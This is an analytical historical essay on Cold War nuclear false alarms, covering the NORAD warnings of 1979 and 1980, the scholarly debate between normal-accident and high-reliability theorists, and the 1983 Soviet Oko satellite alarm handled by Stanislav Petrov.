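The next warning looked far worse. NORAD was testing software with a simulated Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. The computers then automatically sent it to the other command posts. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave Carter the official explanation, most of it written by Harold Brown, the defence secretary. Brown wrote that officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within sixty seconds. The warning satellites and radars were working normally. The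 satellites showed no launches, and the radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. A threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in under six minutes.

The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives a longer time. In its account, the test data ran for three minutes and NORAD took eight minutes to assess that no attack was under way. The figures may differ because Brown counted to the conference's conclusion and the Foundation counted to NORAD's formal assessment. By either figure, officers had used more than half of the ten minutes they might have had before a submarine-launched missile hit.

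Ten fighters took off, as did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war. Neither Carter nor Brown was on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists has since written that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown's account is the better evidence because he wrote it for the president within two weeks, though he had an interest in showing that the system had contained the error. But according to Hart and Goldwater, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions until June 1980 to alert the bomber crews on any indication of an attack. If that rule already applied in November 1979, either the officer did not follow it or Brown's account is incomplete.

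### Counting the missiles

Published accounts of 9 November disagree about how many missiles the screens showed. UPI (2019) gives more than 2,000. Figures like this appear to come from the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, who had served on Carter's National Security Council staff. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the passage. Brzezinski told Gates that Odom woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski said he was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

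The figure of 1,400 appears in the headline of a separate National Security Archive posting, while the Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) refers more loosely to warnings of over a thousand missiles. Only Brown's "over 200" comes from an official writing that month. It counts only submarine-launched missiles, so it does not contradict a total of 1,400.

The figure of 2,200 is the least reliable, because it was published second-hand, seventeen years later. Brzezinski may also have confused the November 1979 false warning with the one on 3 June 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and was caused by a fault that replaced zeros with 2s. A call at three in the morning reporting 2,200 missiles would fit the June warning well. This is conjecture, but it is a reason not to use the story of the three telephone calls as evidence of how close the November warning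 came to a presidential decision.

### The chip

On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines and, eighteen seconds later, showed more. Its officers telephoned NORAD, where nobody had any sign of a launch. The duty controller sent the alert crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines, then had them shut the engines down when the display cleared. Strategic Air Command's display then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed missiles launched from submarines.

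Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also involved routine precautions, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off. It left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours. This is a small but clear example of tight coupling, since a step meant to end the alert led to an aircraft taking off.

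Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent integrated circuit in a communications multiplexer, the machine that turned NORAD's analysis into messages for the other posts. The circuit was randomly changing some of the zeros in the filler messages to 2s, so a report of 000 missiles could become 002 or 200. Officers at NORAD could not see this because they had no display of what they were sending.

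Perrow considered component failures such as a broken chip ordinary. The rest of the incident fits Sagan's argument about safeguards better. The filler messages were meant to make the system safer, but they were formatted like attack reports, so a fault that might have produced gibberish led to a false warning of a Soviet attack.

NORAD tried to find the fault by running its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, while they were still sending data to the other posts. At 3:38 p.m. on 6 June the error came back, and Strategic Air Command again sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The president's airborne command post, which had taxied into position on 3 June, did not move this time. NORAD then switched to a backup computer. A test had also caused a false warning seven months earlier.

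### What NORAD learned

Brown had assured Carter in November that NORAD had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without coordination and warning. In March 1980 General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition. Both men were right in a narrow sense, because the June warnings came from a different fault. NORAD also launched no interceptors in June, so it had apparently improved its procedures for launching them.

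The November repair addressed how false data had entered NORAD's computers but did little to stop the computers from sending false data out, which was the problem in June. Brown had written in November that the system "properly and automatically" sent such warnings to the other command posts, so he treated the feature that spread the error as correct operation. NORAD waited until after June to add a display of its outgoing messages, programs to check them against incoming data, and an alarm for any message that reported missiles. It also changed the layout of the filler messages, and GAO adds that NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning himself. If that last rule had been in force in November, the simulated attack might not have reached the other command posts, though the rule would also delay a real warning.

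NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing software, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the false warning of November 1979, the Pentagon approved a separate test facility in under two months, when such approvals normally took a year or more, and spent 16 million dollars on it. The facility began work on 29 September 1980, too late to help in the search for the faulty chip. In this case leaders did not pay for safety before an accident forced them to, as high-reliability theory assumes they will.

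GAO had also been warning since 1978 about the whole computer system, which by 1981 consisted of 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. Eight contractors had worked on it under four Air Force contracting offices, and NORAD's commander had asked three times, without success, for the programme's managers to move to Colorado. The Joint Chiefs and the Air Force had made NORAD use a standard type of computer that was inadequate for its work. GAO attributed the false warnings to faulty procedures and a lack of checks on outgoing messages, not to any of these wider problems, and judged both the November and June failures preventable.

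That judgement weakens Perrow's case, because if ordinary error checking would have stopped the June warnings, they were not inevitable in his sense. His supporters can reply that each failure looks preventable once someone has found it. After describing the repairs, Hart and Goldwater wrote that there was "no guarantee" against further false alerts and that more would occur. Bruce Blair, the former missile officer, later reported that failures in the warning system continued after 1980 but did not trigger alert measures, which suggests that the organisation had become better at containing its errors but had not eliminated them. GAO was less positive when it testified to Congress in 1985. It saw some similarity to the situation four years earlier and recalled that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

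### The wrong tape

After the November warning, newspapers relying on Pentagon briefings reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. Forty years later, UPI still blamed a lieutenant colonel and his tape. The U.S. Space Force describes the event as a scheduled test of new warning software that was supposed to run on an off-line backup system. Hartinger was not sure whether a person, a computer or both were at fault, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

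That November, the State Department gave NATO allies a more accurate account than the public version, telling them that part of a test tape had gone out by mistake and that no operator had made an error. The public version was simpler and more comforting, as was the later story of the chip. Investigators ran four analyses of the tarnish on the chip's pins and found that it had not caused the failure. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark in the margin. Sagan cites both the tape and the chip as examples of the blame that, in his view, keeps organisations from learning.

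The military withheld information about NORAD's computers and the false warning of November 1979. When Senator Hart visited NORAD that December, his briefers avoided discussing how its computers were connected to the military's worldwide command network. GAO doubted at the time that the network's equipment could do NORAD's work. Unnamed sources had told the *New York Times* that the November warning was not urgent enough to justify notifying senior officials. The Air Force's full report on the incident was still classified in 2012.

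Officials also discounted criticism from Moscow. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter on 14 November that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the opening of a propaganda campaign, and the American reply called it "inaccurate and unacceptable". Brezhnev may well have intended the letter as propaganda, but he was right to be worried, and the system failed again seven months later.

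### The evidence for the optimists

Nobody launched a nuclear weapon or, as far as the documents show, came close to recommending a launch. In November and June, sensors that were independent of NORAD's computers contradicted the false attack, and officers believed the sensors. This is stronger evidence for high-reliability theory than the Tampa warning of 1962, which ended when no explosion occurred. Planners had sent satellite data straight to all four command posts so that officers could compare it with NORAD's version, and the comparison raised doubts within about a minute. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war in June. A commentary in Warrior Maven also calls claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated, noting that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

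These arguments are good, but the checks were less complete than they sound. The radars that would track land-based missiles over the Arctic reported only to NORAD, so the other posts had independent satellite data on such an attack but not independent data from the radars meant to confirm it. In June, officers were also confused about what to do even though they were sure the data were false. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same people could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data, since a staff that has learned to distrust its screens may distrust them when the warning is real.

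Sagan's main objection is that the sensors might have been detecting real missiles when a false warning arrived. Late on the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time, they detected four missiles launched in a Soviet exercise from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. The possible impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. The command posts held a threat assessment conference. Officers cannot dismiss a warning of this kind by comparing satellite and radar data, because the missiles are real and they have to determine where the missiles are going. If the launches had come eleven weeks later, during the chip failure, officers would have had false numbers on one screen and a true detection on another. They would probably still have worked it out, because four missiles do not look like 200,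 but they would have lost their simplest reason for doubting the false numbers, which was that the sensors showed no missiles.

Blair criticized the steps that followed a warning. He thought the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation of an attack had weakened once the military built an option to launch under attack into its war plans in the late 1970s. The president was never called to a conference, which is reassuring about the officers below him but is little evidence of what he would have done with a few minutes to decide.

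### Brown's advice to Carter

Brown's views changed over these months. In November he told Carter that the events gave "considerable reassurance" about the warning system, and Brzezinski passed this on as a vindication. After a minor false warning on 28 May and two others in June, Brown wrote that he considered the situation very serious. On 12 July he advised Carter to prepare for the possibility that "another, unrelated malfunction may someday generate another false alert". According to the National Security Archive, he believed that false warnings were virtually inevitable.

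That part of Brown's advice resembles Perrow's argument. Brown no longer promised that repairs would stop false warnings, and he expected the next one to come from somewhere nobody was looking. The rest of his advice is closer to the Berkeley group's view. He wrote that the country must continue to trust "the human element" of the system, and in a 13 June memo quoted by Time, he told Carter there was "no chance" that anyone would take irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information.

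The two halves are compatible, since a system can produce errors regularly and still have people who catch them. But "no chance" is a stronger claim than the Berkeley scholars made, and stronger than four threat assessment conferences could justify. The officers who caught the errors in 1979 and 1980 needed working sensors, a few minutes, and data that disagreed with the false report. An unrelated malfunction of the kind Brown predicted could take away any of these.

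His assurance also did not cover officers in other countries. In June 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether an American alert might set off the Soviet warning system and start a chain reaction. An unnamed official would not rule it out, but said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones.

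## The high-reliability scholars' reply and the dispute since

Brown's advice to Carter was consistent with both theories. Todd La Porte, a founder of the Berkeley group, also thought them compatible and objected when Sagan presented them as rivals. The *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published the argument in 1994 as a symposium on Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*. La Porte contributed "A Strawman Speaks Up", Perrow wrote in support of the book, La Porte and Gene Rochlin replied to Perrow, and Sagan argued for a political theory of reliability.

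### The 1994 symposium

In his title, La Porte accused Sagan of attacking a theory that nobody at Berkeley held. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, recounts that La Porte denied competing with Perrow and described the Berkeley research as a follow-up to Perrow's. She wrote her history partly as a tribute to La Porte, but the Berkeley group's earlier work supports his account. Rochlin and colleagues began their article on aircraft carriers by granting that the idea of "normal" accidents seemed "as well grounded in experience as in theory".

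The Berkeley scholars also complained that they had described certain organisations and never promised safety. Rochlin had anticipated this misunderstanding in 1993, when he called the label "high reliability organization" necessary but unfortunate because it suggested that an organisation had met a fixed standard. He thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. The group had also declined to give managers recommendations.

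Sagan's book contains an answer to this, since he tested only the claim that good organisation can compensate for human frailty. He needed some general claim of this kind because nobody can predict how a missile base will perform from a description of two aircraft carriers. Karlene Roberts had come close to making such a claim in 1990, when she defined a high-reliability organisation as one that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Sagan has the stronger argument on this point. But if La Porte was right that the work was only descriptive, Sagan could not refute it with archival evidence, and nobody could cite it as a reason for confidence in nuclear weapons either.

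Sagan disputed that the theories are complementary, arguing that they conflict on crucial points, most clearly over redundancy. Each theory may be right about redundancy in different safeguards. But someone deciding whether to keep a bomber circling over Thule has to know which theory applies there, and can't work that out from the claim that the two are complementary.

Perrow also turned down La Porte's peace offer. According to Bourrier, he did not agree that the Berkeley work had grown out of his own, and he suspected the researchers of "going native", or growing too close to the people they studied to judge them. The researchers had taken some precautions. Over three years, a team of three followed two carriers, going to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and the third learned how the tower launched and recovered aircraft,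 so that no one person's impressions would dominate. They typed up their notes every few hours when the ship's work allowed.

This arrangement guards against one researcher's bias, but not against a bias all three share, such as gratitude to the Navy for letting them aboard. Bourrier, who has done similar fieldwork in nuclear power stations, admits that the group published little about its methods and thinks this may have contributed slightly to the later misreadings. Perrow and Sagan had a different handicap because they relied heavily on documents written after the event, often by people with something to protect.

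The argument continued after La Porte and Rochlin's rejoinder. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, places the rejoinder among criticisms about how common normal accidents are, how useful the theory is, and what it implies for politics. He writes that few critics deny that such accidents can happen. According to Mascini, in *Risky Information*, much of the symposium was about the narrower question of whether Sagan had stated high-reliability theory correctly.

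A defender of the Berkeley group can object that near misses do not refute the claim that serious failures are rare. Reliable organisations also make mistakes, but they differ from others in catching them. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais, who doubts that the famous incidents came very close to war, has since made a similar argument. Sagan partly answers this objection, because he examined how each incident ended instead of simply counting incidents. The objection is strong for the warning of November 1979 but weak for the false warnings of 28 October 1962, where there is little sign that anyone caught the error.

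### Politics and accident reports

Sagan's own article shifted attention from machinery to interests. Pidgeon (1997), in *The limits to safety?*, wrote that criticism of the Berkeley research had centred on the political processes that corrupt learning. Using examples from aviation's monitoring systems, he concluded that such problems, and blame in particular, ultimately require political solutions.

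Mascini tested the effect of personal interests at a factory that made basic chemicals. He analysed 208 accident and near-accident reports that employees wrote between 1990 and 1995, and scored the 224 judgements in them for harshness. A harsh judgement accused a colleague outright, exaggerated the consequences, blamed a person instead of the equipment or the organisation, and proposed measures to stop people repeating the error.

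Employees were mildest about people in their own unit and harshest about people in other departments. They were also harsher when an incident had left no visible damage, which Mascini attributes to the smaller chance that the colleague would have to answer for it. Rank had a weaker effect. Employees were mildest about their equals, but only sixteen cases concerned a superior. The three factors together explained about 41 per cent of the variation in harshness.

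Mascini took this as support for normal accident theory, but it is partial support at best. He studied one factory, which the Berkeley group had never called highly reliable, and biased reports don't prove that the factory controlled its hazards badly. His findings still give anyone who uses nuclear archives reason for caution, because most of what historians know about near misses comes from reports that one unit wrote about itself or another. The unit history that called Maultsby's flight over Siberia entirely successful is the kind of document he would expect.

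In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), Hopkins argued that adding interest groups and power to Perrow's theory replaces the theory instead of expanding it. He also thought the theory covered very few accidents, its concepts were badly defined, and parts of it appeared to be wrong. Two years later, according to Bourrier, he concluded that even Three Mile Island was not a normal accident and doubted that any accident could be one.

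Hopkins's point about replacement is persuasive. If an air force hides its errors to protect its budget, the cause is the budget and the secrecy, and a simple system with the same incentives could have the same problem. Perrow and Sagan can reply that interests do more damage in complex systems, where so few people understand what happened that a technician is easier to blame. That is plausible, but it is a new claim and needs its own evidence.

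### Reliability and safety

Engineers criticised both camps for confusing reliability with safety. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define reliability as the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although all its parts did what their designers had specified. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a spurious signal, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines.

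Perrow's definition of an accident assumes that something has failed, so it is a bad fit for such cases and for the Vandenberg test launch, where no component failed either.

Reliability and safety differ unusually sharply in nuclear forces. A missile is reliable if it launches when the president orders it to, and safe if it never launches otherwise. At Malmstrom, General Power gained some readiness by accepting fewer safeguards. The Berkeley scholars wrote of a "culture of reliability", which for a missile crew could mean either obeying orders quickly or questioning them carefully.

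Leveson and colleagues also reject Perrow's grading of whole industries. Engineers choose how tightly to couple a design, so two nuclear plants may differ greatly. Perrow classed space missions as tightly coupled, although spacecraft designers prefer conservative, loosely coupled designs. Some of Leveson and colleagues' counterexamples are weaker. They object that he rated manufacturing as low-risk although chemical plants have many accidents, but he put chemical plants in the most dangerous corner of his chart. They also cite the absence of any accidental nuclear detonation in more than sixty years, which Perrow could accept, since he expects system accidents to be rare.

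Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the organisations in the Berkeley studies were safe largely because they were loosely coupled. Perrow had already said this about air traffic control. The carriers also had slack when the researchers observed them, because it was peacetime and a captain could delay flights or send aircraft elsewhere. On this view, the Berkeley cases support Perrow. The B-52 patrols of October 1962 are some evidence for the other side, because they flew without a reported accident when their commanders had little freedom to stop.

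La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote in 1991 that people in high-reliability organisations know almost everything technical about their work. Few people could have claimed to know that much about Falling Leaves in its first week or NORAD's ten million software instructions. This supports La Porte against Sagan, because it suggests that parts of the nuclear warning system were never the kind of organisation La Porte had described, but it also makes his findings less useful for such systems.

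The engineers' most useful point for nuclear command is that junior staff on a carrier can decide in only one direction. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing, which the Berkeley researchers took as a sign of decentralised authority. Leveson and colleagues point out that the sailor can only send the aircraft round again, which is almost always safe when the sky is empty. Breaking off a landing is more dangerous at a busy airport, where the pilot may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from another runway, and there have been near misses of this kind.

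An officer who doubts a missile warning is in the sailor's position only if waiting is safe. It is fairly safe if his country's forces can survive a first strike. Under launch on warning, however, waiting may mean losing the missiles, so neither choice is plainly safe. Governments can therefore make an officer's judgement more useful by changing the launch plan, even if his training stays the same.

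Leveson and colleagues call Sagan's collection of near misses "masterful" but say it can be read as evidence of either luck or a robust system. The remedy they prefer is to remove the hazard, as NORAD did in 1980 by opening a separate test facility.

### The attempted reconciliation of 2009

In the journal *Human Relations*, Samir Shrivastava and his co-authors tried to reconcile the two theories, arguing that the schools seem to disagree because they look at accidents at different points in time. Perrow replied in a short commentary. Their rejoinder, *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), summarises his objections before answering them.

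By their account, Perrow accepted that the misuse of bureaucratic power could explain some accidents, but he insisted that normal accidents follow from a system's characteristics and are inevitable whether or not an organisation adopts high-reliability practices. He also held that complexity and coupling do not depend on how long a system has operated. He found little value in the merger and wanted to keep his own theory alongside the others, since high-reliability theory could not explain normal accidents.

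Coupling changed over time in the nuclear cases, though perhaps not in a way that refutes Perrow. The American forces were more tightly coupled on 27 October 1962 than two weeks earlier because commanders had put them on alert. Perrow could say that this was a change of policy, and that a system left alone does not become simpler with age. But if coupling can change this much within days, it makes little sense to give "nuclear weapons" one fixed place on a chart.

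### Accidents from mistaken knowledge

Downer agrees with Perrow that some accidents are unavoidable but thinks Perrow missed a class of them. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet while flying between Hawaiian islands on 28 April 1988. The pilots landed, but a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, had fallen to her death.

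Boeing's engineers had planned for a tear in the aluminium skin by dividing it into small panels bounded by straps. The straps were meant to divert a crack so that a single panel would flap open and release the pressure. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Engineers knew that tiny cracks could form around rivets, but they believed that none could grow to 40 inches between inspections. On Flight 243, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets abruptly joined into one longer than 40 inches, and the straps did not stop it.

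In Perrow's terms this was a component failure accident, the kind that careful engineers should be able to prevent. Downer argues that they could not have prevented it, because they were acting on a well-founded belief that turned out to be false. No finite set of tests can show that an engineering theory holds in every condition. He calls the result an epistemic accident, and contrasts it with Perrow's kind:

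| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone predict it? | No | No |
| Where is it likeliest? | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Will the same accident happen again? | Very unlikely | Likely |
| Does it overturn what engineers believed? | Rarely | Yes |
| Can engineers learn much from it? | No | Yes |

The official investigators criticised the airline's maintenance, so an optimist can argue that better inspections might have found the cracks in time. The airline answered that it had complied with the regulator's requirements. Even if the investigators were right, Downer's general point holds, because inspectors too must rely on a theory of how cracks grow when they decide how often to inspect.

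The 1960 moon echoes at Thule look more like an epistemic accident that stopped early than a normal accident. The radar detected a real object that its designers had apparently not allowed for, and the moon was certain to return. The Air Force's confidence that the B28 bomb could not explode in a crash was also a belief about engineering, which the government's own weapons engineers later undermined.

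Downer's list also raises a difficulty for Sagan. If a normal accident is a coincidence that will rarely recur, an organisation has little to learn from it, and its failure to learn is no evidence for Perrow's original theory. When similar trouble recurs, it is probably something more ordinary than a normal accident. For example, a rule keeping tests away from live equipment would have helped in both 1962 and 1979.

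Downer thinks the theories can coexist, since even Perrow regarded normal accidents as a small minority of all accidents. The Berkeley group can work on the rest, except those caused by mistaken knowledge. This division is sensible, but it doesn't settle Sagan's question. A government with nuclear weapons wants to know what share of accidents is unavoidable, and none of these scholars has a figure for it.

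### What would count against each theory

Perrow acknowledged the main obstacle to testing his theory in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote. He said he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. If so, his chart would partly restate the accident record it is supposed to explain. He saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity" and said that others would have to test the scheme on new systems with more rigorous concepts. The engineers who call aircraft carriers loosely coupled are open to the same suspicion, because they already knew that the carriers had been called safe. But they point to features, such as the option of diverting a flight, that anyone can check without consulting the accident record.

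In a fair test, people would grade designs for complexity and coupling without knowing their accident records, then compare systems that share the same hazard. If the complex, tightly coupled ones had no more system accidents over a long enough period, Perrow would be wrong. There might be enough cases to do this for chemical plants, but there aren't for nuclear war. The world has had two or more nuclear powers since 1949. If the chance of accidental war had been 1 per cent in each of the 77 years since then, the chance of avoiding one throughout would be 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46 per cent. At 4 per cent a year, it would be about 4 per cent. The peaceful record is therefore evidence against a very high risk, but it is too short to distinguish a risk of 1 per cent a year from a risk of almost nothing.

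A different problem with high-reliability theory is that its supporters can withdraw the label. If an organisation on the list has a disaster, they can say that it had stopped being highly reliable. Roberts's definition does not help, because it depends on how one counts chances to fail. Dulac and colleagues point out that someone can imagine a hazardous plant failing in any second of the day. That gives it 86,400 chances daily, so a plant that killed people every day could still pass. They would instead compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period. To test the theory itself, researchers would have to measure Sagan's four conditions in advance, in both good and bad organisations, and see whether the organisations that met them later had fewer accidents. If those organisations did not, the theory would be wrong.

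NORAD's records suggest a way to test the two theories without a catastrophe. In the eighteen months to June 1980, about one missile display conference in 26 concerned a possible threat, and officers held about one threat assessment conference for every 37 of those. If the next stage stopped errors equally well, false warnings would bring the president into a conference about once in fourteen years. That figure is only illustrative, since it rests on four threat assessment conferences, one of which concerned real Soviet missiles. But the two theories predict different patterns. If safeguards are independent, each stage should stop most of the errors that reach it. If safeguards share hidden causes of failure, some errors should pass through several stages at once, and false warnings should reach the president more often than the rates at earlier stages imply. Government records could show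 which pattern is right.

### Reform, proliferation and Craig's objection

Sagan's policy advice was more moderate than his theory. He wanted the United States to improve its control over nuclear weapons and give up as many offensive and battlefield weapons as it could. He thought its officers should study past near misses and practise for a crisis that begins with an accidental detonation. He also wanted Washington to help other nuclear states with their safeguards and to discourage more countries from acquiring the bomb. He rejected abolition as utopian, because states could rearm in secret, and he thought an unreliable ban might be more dangerous than the existing arsenals.

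Sagan's opposition to proliferation led him into a long debate with Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations. Waltz had argued in the early 1980s that the spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely, since no rational government would try to conquer a country that could answer with a nuclear strike. They set out their positions in a 1995 book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Waltz treated each state as a single actor that wants to survive. Sagan replied that organisations handle the weapons, and that a radar operator can misread a screen even if the country's leader wants to survive.

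Sagan gave three reasons to expect more trouble in new nuclear states. A poor country that strained to build a bomb may have little money left for safeguards. Where civilians have weak control over the army, they may hesitate to insist on safety rules, and officers may act on their own in a crisis. A small arsenal is also vulnerable to a surprise attack, so a government may let local commanders fire without further permission, or drop the rule that two people must agree. Waltz answered that a state with a handful of bombs has far fewer to protect than the Americans had in 1960, and strong reasons to guard them well.

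Perrow's theory partly supports Waltz here. A few bombs in a locked store, with no radar chain and no bombers in the air, are a much simpler system than Strategic Air Command. That advantage disappears if the owner, fearing a first strike, mounts the bombs on missiles and keeps them ready to fire within minutes. The danger of a new arsenal therefore depends heavily on how its owner deploys it, which neither man can predict from his general argument.

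Campbell Craig, a scholar of international relations, accepted Sagan's evidence in 2012 but argued that Sagan had not followed it to its conclusion. If organisations always make mistakes and states keep having nuclear crises, one of those crises will eventually end in war. Craig also thought that Sagan's two main recommendations worked against each other. A government that spends billions on modernising its arsenal signals to other countries that it means to keep it, as he believed the United States had done with an upgrade announced in 2010. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament, and countries without nuclear weapons notice when they don't. Craig concluded that the only lasting remedy was a world government strong enough to prevent secret rearmament.

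His claim that war must come eventually depends on the risk staying above some minimum. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one accidental war in a century is 63 per cent, and it approaches certainty over longer periods. But if reforms halved the annual risk every ten years, the chance of such a war ever happening would be only about 18 per cent. Sagan's position is coherent if reform can keep reducing the risk in this way.

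Craig had reason to doubt that it can, because safety takes money, discipline and the attention of senior people, and he expected all of these to fade when no enemy seemed close. In 2007 a flight from Minot to Barksdale carried nuclear missiles without anyone noticing, which supports his view. But the long quiet periods in which attention fades also have fewer crises, so errors are less likely to happen when an opponent is expecting an attack.

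The charge that modernisation encourages proliferation applies to some of Sagan's reforms much more than to others. Keeping bombs off patrol aircraft and separating test computers from live ones cost little and are no indication of how long a country intends to stay armed. Buying a new generation of missiles, even ones with better locks, is expensive and suggests that the country intends to stay armed for a long time. Craig's alternative, a world government, would need inspectors, sensors and probably some armed force, and if accident theory applies to every organisation, as he says, it applies to that government too.

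## The 1983 Soviet satellite false alarm

Sagan built his case on American files, and his critics mostly argued about the same incidents, but the best-known false warning of the Cold War was Soviet. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the warning was false. Many people have since credited him with preventing a nuclear war.

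### Looking past the edge of the Earth

The system was called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". Its satellites flew in elongated orbits and watched the American missile fields in turn. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from the physicist Pavel Podvig. According to his *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), each satellite carried a telescope with a mirror about 50 centimetres across and an infrared sensor that detected the heat of a rocket's exhaust. Smaller telescopes probably gave a wide view of the Earth in infrared and visible light. The satellites sent their images directly to a control centre called Serpukhov-15, about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow. Computers there searched the data for launches, and operators used the wide view as a second check.

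The sensors could detect a burning rocket motor against black space but not against the Earth's surface. The satellites therefore viewed the missile fields from the side, at a grazing angle almost along the ground, so that a missile that climbed high enough would stand out against the space beyond the Earth's edge. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that this angle also reduced the reflected sunlight reaching the sensors, because light from Montana had to cross a great deal of air, which absorbed much of it.

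This arrangement does not work for high clouds, which have little air above them. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, so only a little reaches any one satellite. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, a missile field and a satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as a mirror. Forden and colleagues calculate that this happened on 26 September. The satellite Cosmos 1382 was close to the highest point of its orbit, and a line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base would have continued to the sun. As one patch of cloud after another reflected the light, the sensor recorded what looked like a series of launches.

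They call the clouds a guess and cite no weather report. The broader explanation has better support. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, a high-level Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Six months after the alarm, the Soviet Union also launched a warning satellite into geostationary orbit, where it could watch the same missile fields from a very different angle. That would be a sensible remedy for sun glare, which could not affect both satellites at once.

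### A system in its first year

The Soviet armed forces had formally accepted Oko in December 1982, nine months before the alarm. It had been running in a limited way since 1978, but its satellites were unreliable. Only seven of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground. By the time the designers removed these charges in 1983, 11 of 31 satellites had destroyed themselves.

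Published accounts give either seven or nine working satellites on the night of the alarm. Podvig's table of launches supports seven. The Soviet Union had launched two more that year, but one self-destructed in August and the other never reached its working orbit. Nine is probably the number of orbital positions the designers meant to fill.

The Soviet Union also had ground radars at six sites to back up the satellites. Because they work by radio echoes, sunlight on a cloud cannot cause a false detection, and they show more accurately where a missile is going. But a radar can detect a missile only after it has risen above the horizon. Forden and colleagues estimated that the radars would give up to 15 minutes of warning and the satellites perhaps 30, which is why the Soviet Union wanted satellites. These figures imply that the radars would have detected nothing for about the first 15 minutes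 after a real launch from Montana, so the lack of a radar detection during that time could not show that the satellite was wrong.

Another kind of radar, which bounced signals off the upper atmosphere to see over the horizon, could in principle have checked a reported launch much earlier. Podvig writes that these radars disappointed their builders and never played a significant part in the warning system.

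### Petrov's shift

Petrov was a 44-year-old engineer. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which draws on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, describes him as deputy head of the department that maintained Oko's software. He worked regular 12-hour shifts in the control centre to stay familiar with the system. Relations between Moscow and Washington were very bad that month, because a Soviet fighter had just shot down a South Korean airliner.

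BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* gives his 2013 account. A siren sounded and a large red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the warning's reliability as "highest". A minute later it reported a second missile, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the screen changed to "missile strike". According to an interview in the Sun Journal, about 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked towards his post on a mezzanine above the control room, and he shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the operators watching the satellite's pictures could not see any launches.

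Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the computer. His training had taught him that an American attack would be massive, and he could not believe that anyone would start a war with five missiles. He thought an attack out of the blue was unlikely even in 1983. He knew Oko was new and had faults. The warning also seemed too clean to him, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he was not sure one could pass them all under those conditions. He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds that the alarm was false at 50-50. When 23 minutes had passed without an explosion, he knew he had been right.

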